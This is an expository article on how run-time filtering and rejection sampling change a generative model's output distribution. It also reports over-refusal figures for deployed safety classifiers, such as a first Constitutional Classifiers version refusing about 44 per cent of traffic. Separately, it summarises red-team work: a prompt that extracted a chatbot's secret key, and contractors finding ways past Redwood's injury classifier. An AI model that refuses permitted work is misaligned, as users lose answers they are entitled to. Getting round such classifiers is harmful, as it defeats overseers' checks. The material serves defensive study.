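# Filtering and conditioning: how rejecting outputs at run time changes what a generative model produces

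## What it means to filter a generative model and what it means to condition it

A generative model is a computer program that has learned a probability distribution from examples and produces new text, images or movements by sampling from it at random. Some of these outputs may break rules they need to follow. The model behind a coding assistant may produce a database query with a missing bracket, and a warehouse robot's planner may produce a path that runs through a shelf. Developers who cannot accept such outputs often filter them, which means leaving the model unchanged and discarding at run time any output that breaks the rule. Conditioning the model on the rule means sampling from the distribution the model implies given that the output obeys the rule. This conditional distribution is a target, and a given filtering procedure may or may not sample from it.

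Several groups of researchers warn that a filter added after a model has been trained pushes the model away from its high-probability outputs and sometimes makes it produce nonsense. To test this claim, we need to define the model's distribution precisely and say what it would mean to restrict that distribution without damaging it.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

A language model works with tokens: words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. It takes a prompt and the prefix, the part of the output generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The generating program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the output. The probability of a whole output y is therefore a product,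 with one factor for each token:

p(y) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) · …

The prompt stays fixed in this formula. A different prompt gives a different p.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example with simple arithmetic, and *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies it further. In the simplified version, the model generates five tokens, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability at each step. It can therefore produce 32 strings, each with probability 1/32.

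Sampling from p differs from searching for the most likely output. Suppose a model gives one per cent of its probability to an empty reply and spreads the other 99 per cent evenly over a million sensible replies. A sampler returns the empty reply about once in a hundred tries. A search for the most probable output returns it every time, because each sensible reply has a probability of only about one in a million. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) makes the general point that the more varied the good outputs are, the less noise it takes for the most probable output to be degenerate, however well the model fits its data. Degenerate here means empty, endless, repetitive or nonsensical, whether or not the output satisfies a given rule. A bad most-likely output is therefore no evidence that a model's samples are bad, and complaints about search do not apply to filters on samples.

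Many image generators and motion planners start from random noise and turn it into a picture or a path in a series of small steps. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) describes this process for diffusion and flow-matching models. These models also define a distribution that one can sample from, but it is over pictures or paths instead of strings.

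### The constraint and the conditional distribution

A constraint is a yes-or-no test on a finished output. C(y) = 1 if the output y passes, in which case y is called valid, and C(y) = 0 if it fails. In the toy case, the valid outputs are 00000 and every string that starts with 1, or 17 of the 32 strings. In practice, the test might be whether a parser accepts a file as JSON, a common data format, or whether a path avoids every obstacle on a map. Some constraints can't be tested exactly. For example, nobody can write a program that decides without error whether a reply is harmful, so developers use a trained classifier instead, and its results can differ from the intended constraint.

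The acceptance rate, Z, is the probability that one draw from the model passes:

Z = Σ p(y) C(y), summed over all outputs y.

For the toy model, Z is 17/32. Its value depends on the model, the prompt and the constraint. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an openly available language model, for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one around 90 per cent of the time, so the acceptance rate for the constraint "ends in 1" was about 0.9. The same prompt would give a far lower rate for the constraint "is exactly five digits long", because it doesn't specify a length.

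The conditional distribution, g, is the model's distribution restricted to valid outputs and rescaled so that it sums to one:

g(y) = p(y) C(y) / Z.

Conditioning sets the probability of every invalid output to zero and multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1/Z, so the relative odds of the valid outputs do not change. In the toy case, each of the 17 valid strings has probability 1/17.

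Preserving the odds between outputs matters more when some outputs are better than others. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025) describe a code model completing a call to PyTorch, a programming library, with a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57.44 per cent to `matrix_rank`, a name that the user's version of the library no longer accepts. It gives 19.21 per cent to `linalg.matrix_rank`, the current name of the same function, and 0.20 per cent to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else. Requiring that the function exist rules out the first. The second is about 96 times as probable as the third under both p and g. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) distinguish conditioning from any other way of producing valid strings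 by whether it preserves these relative probabilities.

### Why the conditional distribution is the standard

Plenty of distributions satisfy a constraint. A program that prints 00000 every time satisfies the toy one. To say that g is the right one to aim at takes a measure of how far a distribution has moved from the model, and the usual choice is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

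KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2.

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p‖q) is infinite whenever q rules out something that p can produce, and every q that enforces the constraint does this when Z is below one. KL(p‖q) therefore cannot rank these distributions by how far they are from the model, but KL(q‖p) can.

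The ranking takes one line of algebra. Let q be any distribution that produces only valid outputs. On valid outputs p(y) equals Z · g(y), by the definition of g. Put that into the formula and it splits in two:

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) + log(1/Z).

The first term is never negative and is zero only when q equals g, and the second term is the same for every q. So of all the distributions that satisfy the constraint, g is the closest to the model, at a distance of log(1/Z). Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) call g the gold model for this reason in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) had earlier described the same aim of meeting a constraint at the smallest distance from the original model.

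In the toy case, any method that enforces the constraint must diverge from the original model by at least log₂(32/17), or about 0.91 bits. The program that always prints 00000 diverges by 5 bits. The difference of about 4.09 bits is KL(q‖g), which measures how much of the program's divergence the constraint doesn't require.

Distortion is the difference between the distribution a procedure samples from and g. If it were measured against p, the claim that filters distort would be trivially true, because any method that enforces a constraint the model sometimes breaks, including conditioning, must change p.

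The distribution g is not a standard of quality, because it keeps the model's odds among valid outputs even where the model is wrong. If a model gives a well-formed but mistaken database query twice the probability of the correct one, so does g. A developer who wants the best answer rather than a representative one may reasonably prefer another distribution. But g is useful as a baseline because it shows what the constraint alone does to the output, so we can attribute any further change to the procedure.

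### Where a system can intervene

The earliest point to intervene is before generation begins. A company that wants short, polite replies from a support chatbot can put an instruction in the prompt, or it can train the model further on such replies, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Both are forms of steering, as is guidance, which nudges an image or motion model toward valid outputs at each sampling step. Steering replaces p with a distribution intended to have a higher acceptance rate, but it seldom brings that rate to one. According to *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), prompts and fine-tuning change the probabilities of continuations, but only a mask removes continuations from the support, the set of those with probability above zero. Kim and colleagues add that standard fine-tuning never drives any token's probability to exactly zero, so an output that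 was possible before remains possible.

A system can also restrict a model's output at each token, commonly to produce valid JSON. After an opening brace, the JSON format permits only a quotation mark, a closing brace or white space. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from those tokens. This is called token masking or constrained decoding. It is now common in programs for running language models. According to Özgü and colleagues, SGLang offers the masking engines XGrammar and Outlines as options, and vLLM also offers XGrammar.

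Whole-output rejection checks an output only once it is complete. For example, a robot's planner can sample an entire path, check it against the map, discard it if it hits an obstacle, and repeat until it finds a collision-free path. If the planner can keep sampling for as long as it needs, the paths it returns follow g exactly, as the next section explains. The "prefix filters" in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) are a compromise between whole-output rejection and masking. They abandon a sample partway through, once its prefix matches a known error, and start again.

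Systems with safety classifiers usually take a simpler approach, blocking a failed output and showing the user a refusal without drawing again. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) says that generative models are increasingly paired with such classifiers. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) gives the example of Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier that reads the prompt and the finished response and labels the content safe or unsafe, without influencing how the model generates. The distribution over what users see is therefore not quite g. Each passing reply keeps its original probability p(y), without the factor 1/Z, and the refusal message gets the remaining 1 − Z. The passing replies have the same odds relative to one another as they do under the model.

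### The claim that filtering distorts

Roush, Basu and colleagues (2023) come close to the popular form of the claim in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*. They built a writing assistant that removes words from a model's vocabulary before each draw, such as every word containing the letter "e". They write that the more tokens a user filters out, and the more probable those tokens were, the likelier the model is to end up in "degenerate states", with gibberish, repetitive text or other undesirable behavior. They make this remark in their discussion and report no count of how often it happened. They also find that most models write compelling text even under significant constraints.

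Park and colleagues state the claim technically: "structured decoding distorts the LLM's learned language distribution". Structured decoding is their term for methods that restrict the choice of tokens during generation. Li and colleagues write that constrained decoding distorts the model's "output intent", which in their mathematics means the relative probabilities the model gives to complete sequences. Özgü and colleagues write that masking often steers generation toward "unnatural or degraded outputs".

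These statements make a mathematical claim, that the procedure samples from a distribution other than g, and a claim about quality, that the outputs get worse. Park and colleagues infer the second from the first when they argue that outputs whose likelihoods are out of proportion to the model's are ultimately low-quality. The inference is plausible for a good model, whose odds carry information about which valid outputs are sensible. But the mathematics doesn't establish it, because g is only as good as the model, so it needs separate evidence.

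In all four papers, the claim applies only to filtering that removes tokens during generation. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) states that disabling tokens can amplify low-probability outputs, and that rejecting and redrawing whole outputs avoids this but takes more computation.

The field uses "filter" for several different operations, which blurs that line. In Roush and colleagues' program, a "filter" is a mask on tokens. In *Don't Walk the Line*, it is a classifier that runs on finished outputs. Gadginmath and colleagues use "safety filtering" for a correction applied at every step of sampling. *CSF* (2026), which concerns generated human-like motion and other movement, uses the term for replacing the sampler's current estimate of a motion with a corrected one. Both methods repair a sample and discard nothing. Kim and colleagues call g itself the "gold filtered model", so in their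 usage a filtered model has no distortion by definition. Roush and colleagues' warning concerns filters that mask a model's vocabulary, so a safety team would be wrong to conclude from it that an output classifier, which leaves the vocabulary unchanged, is making its chatbot incoherent.

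## Rejecting a whole output and drawing again

Statisticians call whole-output rejection "rejection sampling". After each failure the program draws again from the same prompt and keeps nothing from the failed attempt.

### Why unlimited redrawing gives the conditional distribution

Take any valid output y. The program returns y on the first draw with probability p(y). To return y on the second draw, it must first fail, which happens with probability 1 − Z, and then draw y, so the probability is (1 − Z) · p(y). For the third draw it is (1 − Z)² · p(y), and so on. Adding these up gives a geometric series:

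P(program returns y) = p(y) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y) / Z.

This is g(y), the conditional distribution. The program never returns an invalid output, so it samples from g exactly.

The proof assumes that Z is above zero and that every draw comes independently from the same p. It assumes nothing about how the model works or what the test checks, so it covers pictures and robot paths as well as text. It doesn't cover a program that adds the failed attempt to the prompt and requests a better one, because changing the prompt changes p.

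Suppose a model gives one of four replies to a prompt: A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.09 and D with 0.01. If a rule forbids A, the acceptance rate is 0.40, and redrawing until a reply is accepted returns B with probability 0.75, C with 0.225 and D with 0.025. This distributes A's 0.60 among the other three replies in proportion to their original probabilities, so B is still 30 times as probable as D.

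### What exactness costs

Let N be the expected number of draws. The program always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − Z it rejects the output and starts over, so N = 1 + (1 − Z) · N. Solving for N gives 1/Z. The four-reply example needs 2.5 draws on average, and a constraint that the model meets once in a million tries needs a million.

The acceptance rate also fixes how far g lies from the model, as the algebra in the previous section showed:

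KL(g‖p) = log(1/Z).

In the example, the divergence is log₂(2.5), or about 1.32 bits. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of draws. Whole-output rejection therefore takes little computation when the model usually satisfies the constraint, but it becomes impractical when the model almost never does. Some other exact samplers need far less computation.

### When the filter makes mistakes

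If a classifier approximates the constraint, redrawing until an output passes is equivalent to sampling from the model's distribution conditional on passing the classifier. Valid outputs that the classifier wrongly rejects never appear. Every output that passes, including invalid ones, becomes more probable by a factor of 1/Z, where Z is the probability that a single draw passes.

Some filters accept an output on one run and reject it on another. Let a(y) be the probability that such a filter accepts y. By the same series, the probability of returning y is p(y) · a(y) / Z, where Z is now the sum of p(y) · a(y) over all outputs. Two outputs keep their relative odds only if the filter accepts both with equal probability.

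Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, built a filter of this kind. They gave a customer-service chatbot a secret key, told it never to reveal the key, and attacked it with one prompt that had extracted the key in 20 of 100 earlier tries. Six copies of a similar language model then voted on each reply. If four or more disapproved, the chatbot drew a new one. Collecting 1,000 approved replies took 1,137 draws. Of the 137 rejections, only one was a mistake, but 32 of the approved replies were unsafe.

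From these counts, about 15 per cent of the draws were unsafe, and the checkers passed 19 per cent of the unsafe ones. Filtering therefore barely changed the odds of the safe replies relative to one another, while it cut the share of unsafe replies from about 15 per cent to 3.2 per cent. Redrawing increased the number of replies the chatbot had to write by only 14 per cent, but checking added much more to the cost. Watts and Sokol estimate that one vote costs 1.41 times as much as one reply, and their formula divides the cost of a draw and its checks by the acceptance rate. With six voters, the formula gives nearly eleven times the cost of an unchecked reply.

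### Retry limits and refusals

A deployed program can't redraw forever. Suppose it stops after n failed draws and returns a fallback, such as a refusal message or an empty string. The fallback then has probability (1 − Z)ⁿ. The valid outputs share the remaining probability in proportion to g, so each valid output y has probability g(y) · [1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ].

For the four replies above, a limit of three draws and a limit of one give these probabilities:

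| | Model | Unlimited redrawing | At most three draws | One draw, then refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (forbidden) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.750 | 0.588 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| Fallback | – | 0 | 0.216 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the blocking arrangement common in chatbots. In every column, B remains 30 times as probable as D. A retry limit doesn't change the odds among valid outputs, and all of the distortion it causes comes from the fallback.

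That distortion can be large. With an acceptance rate of 0.01, the program needs 100 draws on average to get an accepted output, but with a limit of 100 draws it gives up about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). Getting that below 1 per cent requires a limit of 459 draws. With an acceptance rate of 0.1, a program limited to 100 draws gives up only about once in 38,000 runs.

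The choice of fallback can make a filter appear to produce degenerate output. If a developer returns an empty string after the last failed attempt, empty outputs will become more common as the filter rejects more often. They come from the retry limit, so the model will appear to produce empty replies even if it never does.

### Redrawing for the same prompt or dropping the pair

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, but using many prompts can introduce a new error. Someone building a dataset or measuring a filter may generate one output for each prompt and drop every pair whose output fails. This resembles rejection sampling but does not draw again for the same prompt after a failure.

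Users might send two prompts equally often, an easy one with an acceptance rate of 0.9 and a hard one with 0.1. If the program redraws until it succeeds, each prompt supplies half of the results, but if it drops the failures, the easy prompt supplies 90 per cent. In general, dropping failures weights each prompt's share by its acceptance rate. The surviving outputs for any single prompt still follow g, but the collection shifts toward prompts with higher acceptance rates.

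*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening for AI agents, shows how badly dropping refusals can bias a measurement. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4 per cent of toxin sequences and 6.6 per cent of benign ones. If an evaluator began with equal numbers of each and dropped the refusals, toxins would make up only about 20 per cent of the remaining sequences. Leaving out refusals, instead of counting those sequences as flagged hazardous, changed the measured rate of correct detections by an order of magnitude.

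### The injury filter at Redwood Research

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early test of whole-output rejection in which people judged the quality of the filtered text. The researchers, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used models that are tiny by current standards. Their system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth without introducing a physical injury to any character. Injury included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

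The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, an openly available language model that the team had trained further on a large archive of fan fiction. The filter was a smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on 166,210 snippets, each a prompt with its completion, that contractors had labeled for injury. The team trained four versions of the filter, one on only ordinary story data and the others also on growing numbers of adversarial examples, which were passages about injuries that people or software had written to get past an earlier version. For each prompt, the system sampled up to 100 completions and returned one that passed, or nothing if all 100 failed.

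The classifier gave each completion a score between 0 and 1, and the team had to choose the score above which a completion would be rejected. Contractors compared pairs of completions from the unfiltered generator and picked the better one, with ties counting as half a win for each side. From these comparisons the team estimated how often a filtered completion would beat an unfiltered one at each threshold. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that filtering had made no difference to quality. The team chose the strictest threshold at which they could still be confident that the rate was above 48 per cent. This threshold was about 0.002.

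To choose among training runs, they also compared classifiers at the threshold that kept the KL divergence from the unfiltered generator to 0.5. Since KL(g‖p) = log(1/Z), limiting the divergence limits how much the filter can reject. For a single prompt, a divergence of 0.5, using natural logarithms, corresponds to an acceptance rate of about 61 per cent.

Without the filter, 2.4 per cent of completions on ordinary prompts contained an injury. The four filtered systems performed as follows:

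| Classifier trained on | Quality (50% = no change) | Harmless completions rejected | Injuries after filtering | Prompts left empty, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story data only | 49.3% | 25.5% | 0.0030% | 4 |
| Plus hand-written attacks | 49.6% | 27.0% | 0.0049% | 3 |
| Plus paraphrased attacks | 49.2% | 27.8% | 0.0034% | 9 |
| Plus tool-assisted attacks | 49.4% | 24.5% | 0.0022% | 13 |

Even the simplest classifier cut injuries by a factor of about 800. This figure is rough because each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 injurious completions in the test set, and the 95 per cent interval for the simplest one runs from zero to 0.007 per cent. There were also too few misses to tell whether the adversarial examples helped on ordinary prompts. They did help against deliberate attacks, where contractors with a rewriting tool needed 13 minutes to find a way past the first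 classifier and 26 to find one past the last.

The quality scores are close to 50 per cent partly because the team chose the thresholds to keep them there. The team also recorded a tie, without asking anyone, whenever the unfiltered completion in a pair would itself have passed the filter. This is fair on average because filtering is equivalent to conditioning, so an unfiltered completion that passes is a draw from the same distribution as a filtered one. But only the remaining pairs could then move the score away from 50 per cent. If the filter would have rejected 30 per cent of the unfiltered completions, an overall score of 49.4 per cent implies that the filtered completion won about 48 per cent of those pairs, which is still a small loss.

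The raters hardly noticed the effect of filtering, even though the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless completions. One classifier rejected a sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck, which followed a passage on chemical alarms. These systems therefore sampled from the generator's distribution conditional on the classifier's approval, which is noticeably narrower than the distribution conditional on there being no injury. Pairwise comparisons may not be the best way to detect this narrowing, because each one shows a rater a single sentence from each system, and a loss of variety would show up only across many sentences.

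The empty completions account for very little of the drop in quality. The team scored each one as a loss, so 13 in 5,000 can lower the average by at most 0.26 points. Many of the prompts that led to them made an injury hard to avoid. In one, a character fires a paintball that hits another. In another, Mario has 30 seconds to escape an underground city before it blows up. But one was a medical definition of an abnormal heartbeat, which suggests that some prompts failed because their subject triggered the classifier.

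Ziegler and colleagues report that their classifiers rejected 25 to 30 per cent of random snippets but 50 to 60 per cent of the completions that the generator proposed while the system was running. The rates differ because a set of random snippets contains one completion per prompt, whereas a running system keeps drawing until a completion passes. A hard prompt therefore adds many more rejections to the running system's count than an easy one.

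Ten prompts are enough to reproduce the gap. Suppose nine have an acceptance rate of 0.75 and the tenth has a rate of 0.1. If the model generates one completion per prompt, the filter rejects 31.5 per cent on average. If it redraws until every prompt has an accepted completion, the nine easy prompts need an average of 12 draws in total and the hard prompt needs 10, nearly half of the computation. The filter then rejects 12 of the 22 draws, or 55 per cent.

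The team had to correct for the same imbalance when measuring injuries. Just counting the injurious snippets among those accepted in their test set would have amounted to dropping pairs, giving hard prompts too little weight. So they estimated each prompt's acceptance rate from 100 completions and weighted the prompt by one over that rate, which restores the mix that redrawing would produce. With so few missed injuries, the correction made little difference. For the simplest classifier, the unweighted rate works out at about 0.0028 per cent, compared with the reported 0.0030 per cent.

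Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a strict filter may not work for other tasks, and that quality might suffer more if the system built a longer story one sentence at a time. The proof above doesn't apply to that second case, because a system that filters each sentence and keeps it before writing the next is not rejecting whole stories.

### How often deployed classifiers block harmless replies

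A strict filter has little downside in a story generator, where almost any harmless sentence will do. In a chatbot that blocks without redrawing, each wrongful rejection leaves a user without an answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has published several measurements of how often wrongful rejections happen.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's output, that screen for help with making weapons. After each token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, which would be awkward if the system might later withdraw the whole answer and start another. Because the system doesn't draw again, a harmful request also has only one chance to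 get something past the filter.

The first version, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, protected well but was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version with the same coverage refused about 1.74 per cent. A further version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

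A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a rate of 0.05 per cent, or one exchange in 2,000, after running their system in shadow mode on real traffic and recording what it would have flagged. The system replaces the separate input check with a two-stage classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. The first stage checks everything, and only what it flags goes to the second, which requires more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there leads to a second check, not a refusal. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage, a very small classifier that reads the signals Claude has already computed while writing. The final system needs less than a fortieth of the computation required to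 run the team's single large classifier on everything. According to *Exstill* (2026), which reviews how the large developers screen their traffic, Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1 per cent of computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

The earlier figure of 0.38 per cent and the later one of 0.05 per cent are not directly comparable. The first is an increase over what the unguarded model already refused, the second is a rate of flags, and the two systems looked for different ranges of weapons. Both are rates of wrongful blocking only if nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, which is plausible but can't be inferred from either figure. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more on questions about chemistry, so a chemistry student is more likely to be refused a legitimate answer than the average over all traffic suggests.

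Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models, but the published work covers a filter on prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and passed the uncertain cases, about 8 per cent, to a full language model. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as the language model alone and made slightly fewer errors, though the error bars were wide. Such a filter rejects prompts rather than outputs, so it changes which prompts get an answer but not the model's distribution of outputs for each of those prompts.

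## What remains when the likely outputs are removed

Redrawing until an output passes, with no limit on attempts, samples exactly from g, but g may consist largely of bad output. Conditioning removes the invalid outputs and keeps the relative probabilities the model gave the rest. If a model rarely satisfies a constraint, and often writes nonsense when it does, even a filter that never errs will release a lot of nonsense.

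### How much more common a flaw can become

Let E be any property that an output might have, such as being nonsense, and let p(E) be the probability that one draw from the model has it. After filtering, the probability of E is the probability that a draw both has the property and passes, divided by the acceptance rate. A draw can't do both more often than it has the property, so:

P(E after filtering) = P(E and valid) / Z ≤ p(E) / Z.

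Suppose 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs are nonsense and 0.2 per cent satisfy a constraint. If all the nonsense satisfies the constraint, it makes up half of what the filter releases, compared with one output in a thousand without the filter. The procedure has not departed from g, because half of the model's outputs that satisfy the constraint were already nonsense.

Nonsense often does pass. Many constraints only forbid things, and a string of unrelated words seldom breaks a rule against insults or injuries.

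The bound describes the worst case. The exact factor by which E becomes more common is the pass rate of outputs with the property divided by the overall pass rate. If a developer accepted only replies whose length in letters is a multiple of 500, about 0.2 per cent would pass, but the share of nonsense would hardly change because a reply's length has little to do with whether it makes sense. A low acceptance rate does damage when the filter rejects good outputs at a much higher rate than bad ones.

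A filter with a high acceptance rate can't make any flaw much more common. At a rate of 0.75, the increase is at most a third, which helps explain why raters hardly noticed Redwood Research's injury filter.

Some flaws are so serious that even a small probability matters. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) discusses harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. These are too rare to measure by drawing samples and counting, but almost certain to occur if a model is used enough. If a filter accepts only 0.1 per cent of outputs, a harmful output that passes it rises in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. A developer who tested only the unfiltered model would probably never have seen it.

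### Why a model's rare outputs are its least reliable

Any particular reply of a few hundred words has a minute probability because there are so many other sensible replies, so low probability alone doesn't make an output suspect. Problems arise when the valid outputs are improbable as a group, because they then no longer far outnumber the nonsense that the model occasionally produces.

Some of that nonsense comes from the way models learn. During training, a language model predicts the next word of real text and incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is infinite if p is zero, so training pushes the model to leave a little probability on every word, including words that make no sense in context. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture:

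model = λ · true distribution + (1 − λ) · nearly uniform noise.

Here λ is a number close to one that varies with the prefix. Adding the noise is a form of smoothing, an old technique for keeping a model's probabilities above zero.

Suppose λ is 0.99 at every step and the vocabulary has 50,000 words. The noise gives each word about one chance in five million, but it accounts for 1 per cent of all draws. About 63 per cent of 100-word replies then contain at least one word drawn from the noise.

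One such word can make the rest of a passage incoherent. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four words in its training text. Without smoothing, the model writes passages that make sense locally. With uniform smoothing, a passage about a medical disorder suddenly turns into a list of unrelated words and fragments. Once the model draws a word that never followed the previous ones in training, it has no counts for the new context, so it draws the next word from the uniform distribution that smoothing added.

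Developers commonly deal with this by truncation, which removes improbable words before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95. Hewitt and colleagues interpret truncation as an attempt to undo the smoothing. Switching from no truncation to top-p raised the score for resemblance to human text from 0.589 to 0.874 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and from 0.882 to 0.944 for the largest.

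Truncation discards improbable words to improve quality, but a constraint that the model usually breaks discards its probable outputs, so using both can leave no acceptable outputs. After the single word "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p at 0.95 keeps only that word. If a filter then rejects every text about Donald Trump, the acceptance rate is zero, and redrawing will never produce a text about another Donald. Without truncation, the model can still produce texts about other Donalds, but it can also produce the improbable words that lower quality.

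The idea that a model's rare outputs contain too much nonsense is hard to test on real language, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained one model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the true probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on samples of that language and compared their probabilities with the true ones.

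The new models gave too little probability to sentences from the language, especially rarer ones. To find out where the missing probability had gone, the team randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced up to 30 tokens in sentences. The models gave these corrupted sentences too much probability. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the shortfall, but the improvement leveled off before eliminating it.

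When a filter removes the likely outputs, what remains depends on how likely the model makes rare good text compared with rare scrambled text. LeBrun and colleagues found that models make scrambled text too likely relative to rare good text. Their models were small by current standards, however, and they note that the artificial language was probably less structured than a natural one.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to distrust improbable words more than probable ones. Suppose a model always gives each word at least 95 per cent of its true probability. The true probabilities of the words that could come next add up to one, so the model gives those words at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for all the impossible words together, so any word the model gives more than 0.05 must be possible.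 Below that threshold, a word may be possible or impossible, and its probability alone doesn't show which.

They also trace some of these errors to the model's last layer. The layer computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can produce only some of the possible distributions and has to approximate the others. More training data would not remove this limit.

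Tests of larger models have measured accuracy instead of probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the correct answer was a high-probability sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable sequence of words, although the decoding rule was the same. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports the same pattern for OpenAI's o1, which scored 92 per cent on the most probable answers and 47 per cent on the least probable. Both models are old, and neither test involved a filter, but the results suggest that a model makes more mistakes when only improbable answers satisfy a constraint.

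### Why filter errors matter most on hard prompts

The discussion so far assumes that the filter applies the constraint perfectly. When the filter is a classifier that makes mistakes, the share of accepted outputs that violate the constraint depends on how often the model violates it before filtering.

Take a filter that misses 1 per cent of violations and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good outputs. If a fraction v of draws violate the rule, Bayes' rule gives the share of violations among the accepted outputs:

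0.01v / [0.01v + 0.80(1 − v)].

Redwood's generator produced injuries in 2.4 per cent of draws on ordinary prompts. At that rate, 100,000 draws contain 2,400 violations and 97,600 good outputs. The filter accepts 24 of the violations and 78,080 of the good outputs, so 0.03 per cent of what it releases is bad. On a prompt where 99 per cent of draws violate, it accepts 990 of the 99,000 violations and 800 of the 1,000 good outputs, so 55 per cent of what it releases is bad, even though its error rates haven't changed. Most of the released outputs are violations whenever the draws contain more than 80 violations for each good output.

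In an early online discussion of the injury project, Redwood's researchers suspected that if the classifier rejected a prompt's first 99 completions and accepted the 100th, it was unusually likely to be wrong about the 100th. With the error rates above, a prompt with 2.4 per cent violations would produce 99 rejections in a row less than once in 10⁶⁵ attempts, while a prompt with 99 per cent violations would do so about 17 per cent of the time. A long run of rejections is therefore strong evidence that the prompt is hard, and an accepted output on a hard prompt is more likely than not to be a mistake.

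The researchers pointed out that the system could use this evidence while it runs, by making the filter stricter after each rejection. A retry limit is a cruder way to do this. If the program gives up after ten draws, it returns nothing on 83 per cent of attempts at the hard prompt, and the chance of releasing a violation falls from 55 to 9 per cent. The fallback, which accounted for all the distortion in the previous section, therefore prevents most of the harm on this prompt. On the ordinary prompt, the program gives up about once in four million attempts.

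Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separates these effects in a formula for the chance that a program limited to N draws releases a correct output. This chance equals the probability that the filter accepts at least one draw, multiplied by the share of accepted outputs that are correct. More draws raise the probability of acceptance toward one but don't change the share that are correct, so the chance of releasing a correct output levels off at that share.

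In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write short programs and accepted those that passed the unit tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set of tests. The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some of these models, a program that had passed the original tests was less likely to be correct than a single program from GPT-4o, so unlimited redrawing could not have made them as accurate as GPT-4o.

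Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. For realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computation cost nothing, and for some weak models it was zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The same effect appeared in the run of 99 rejections.

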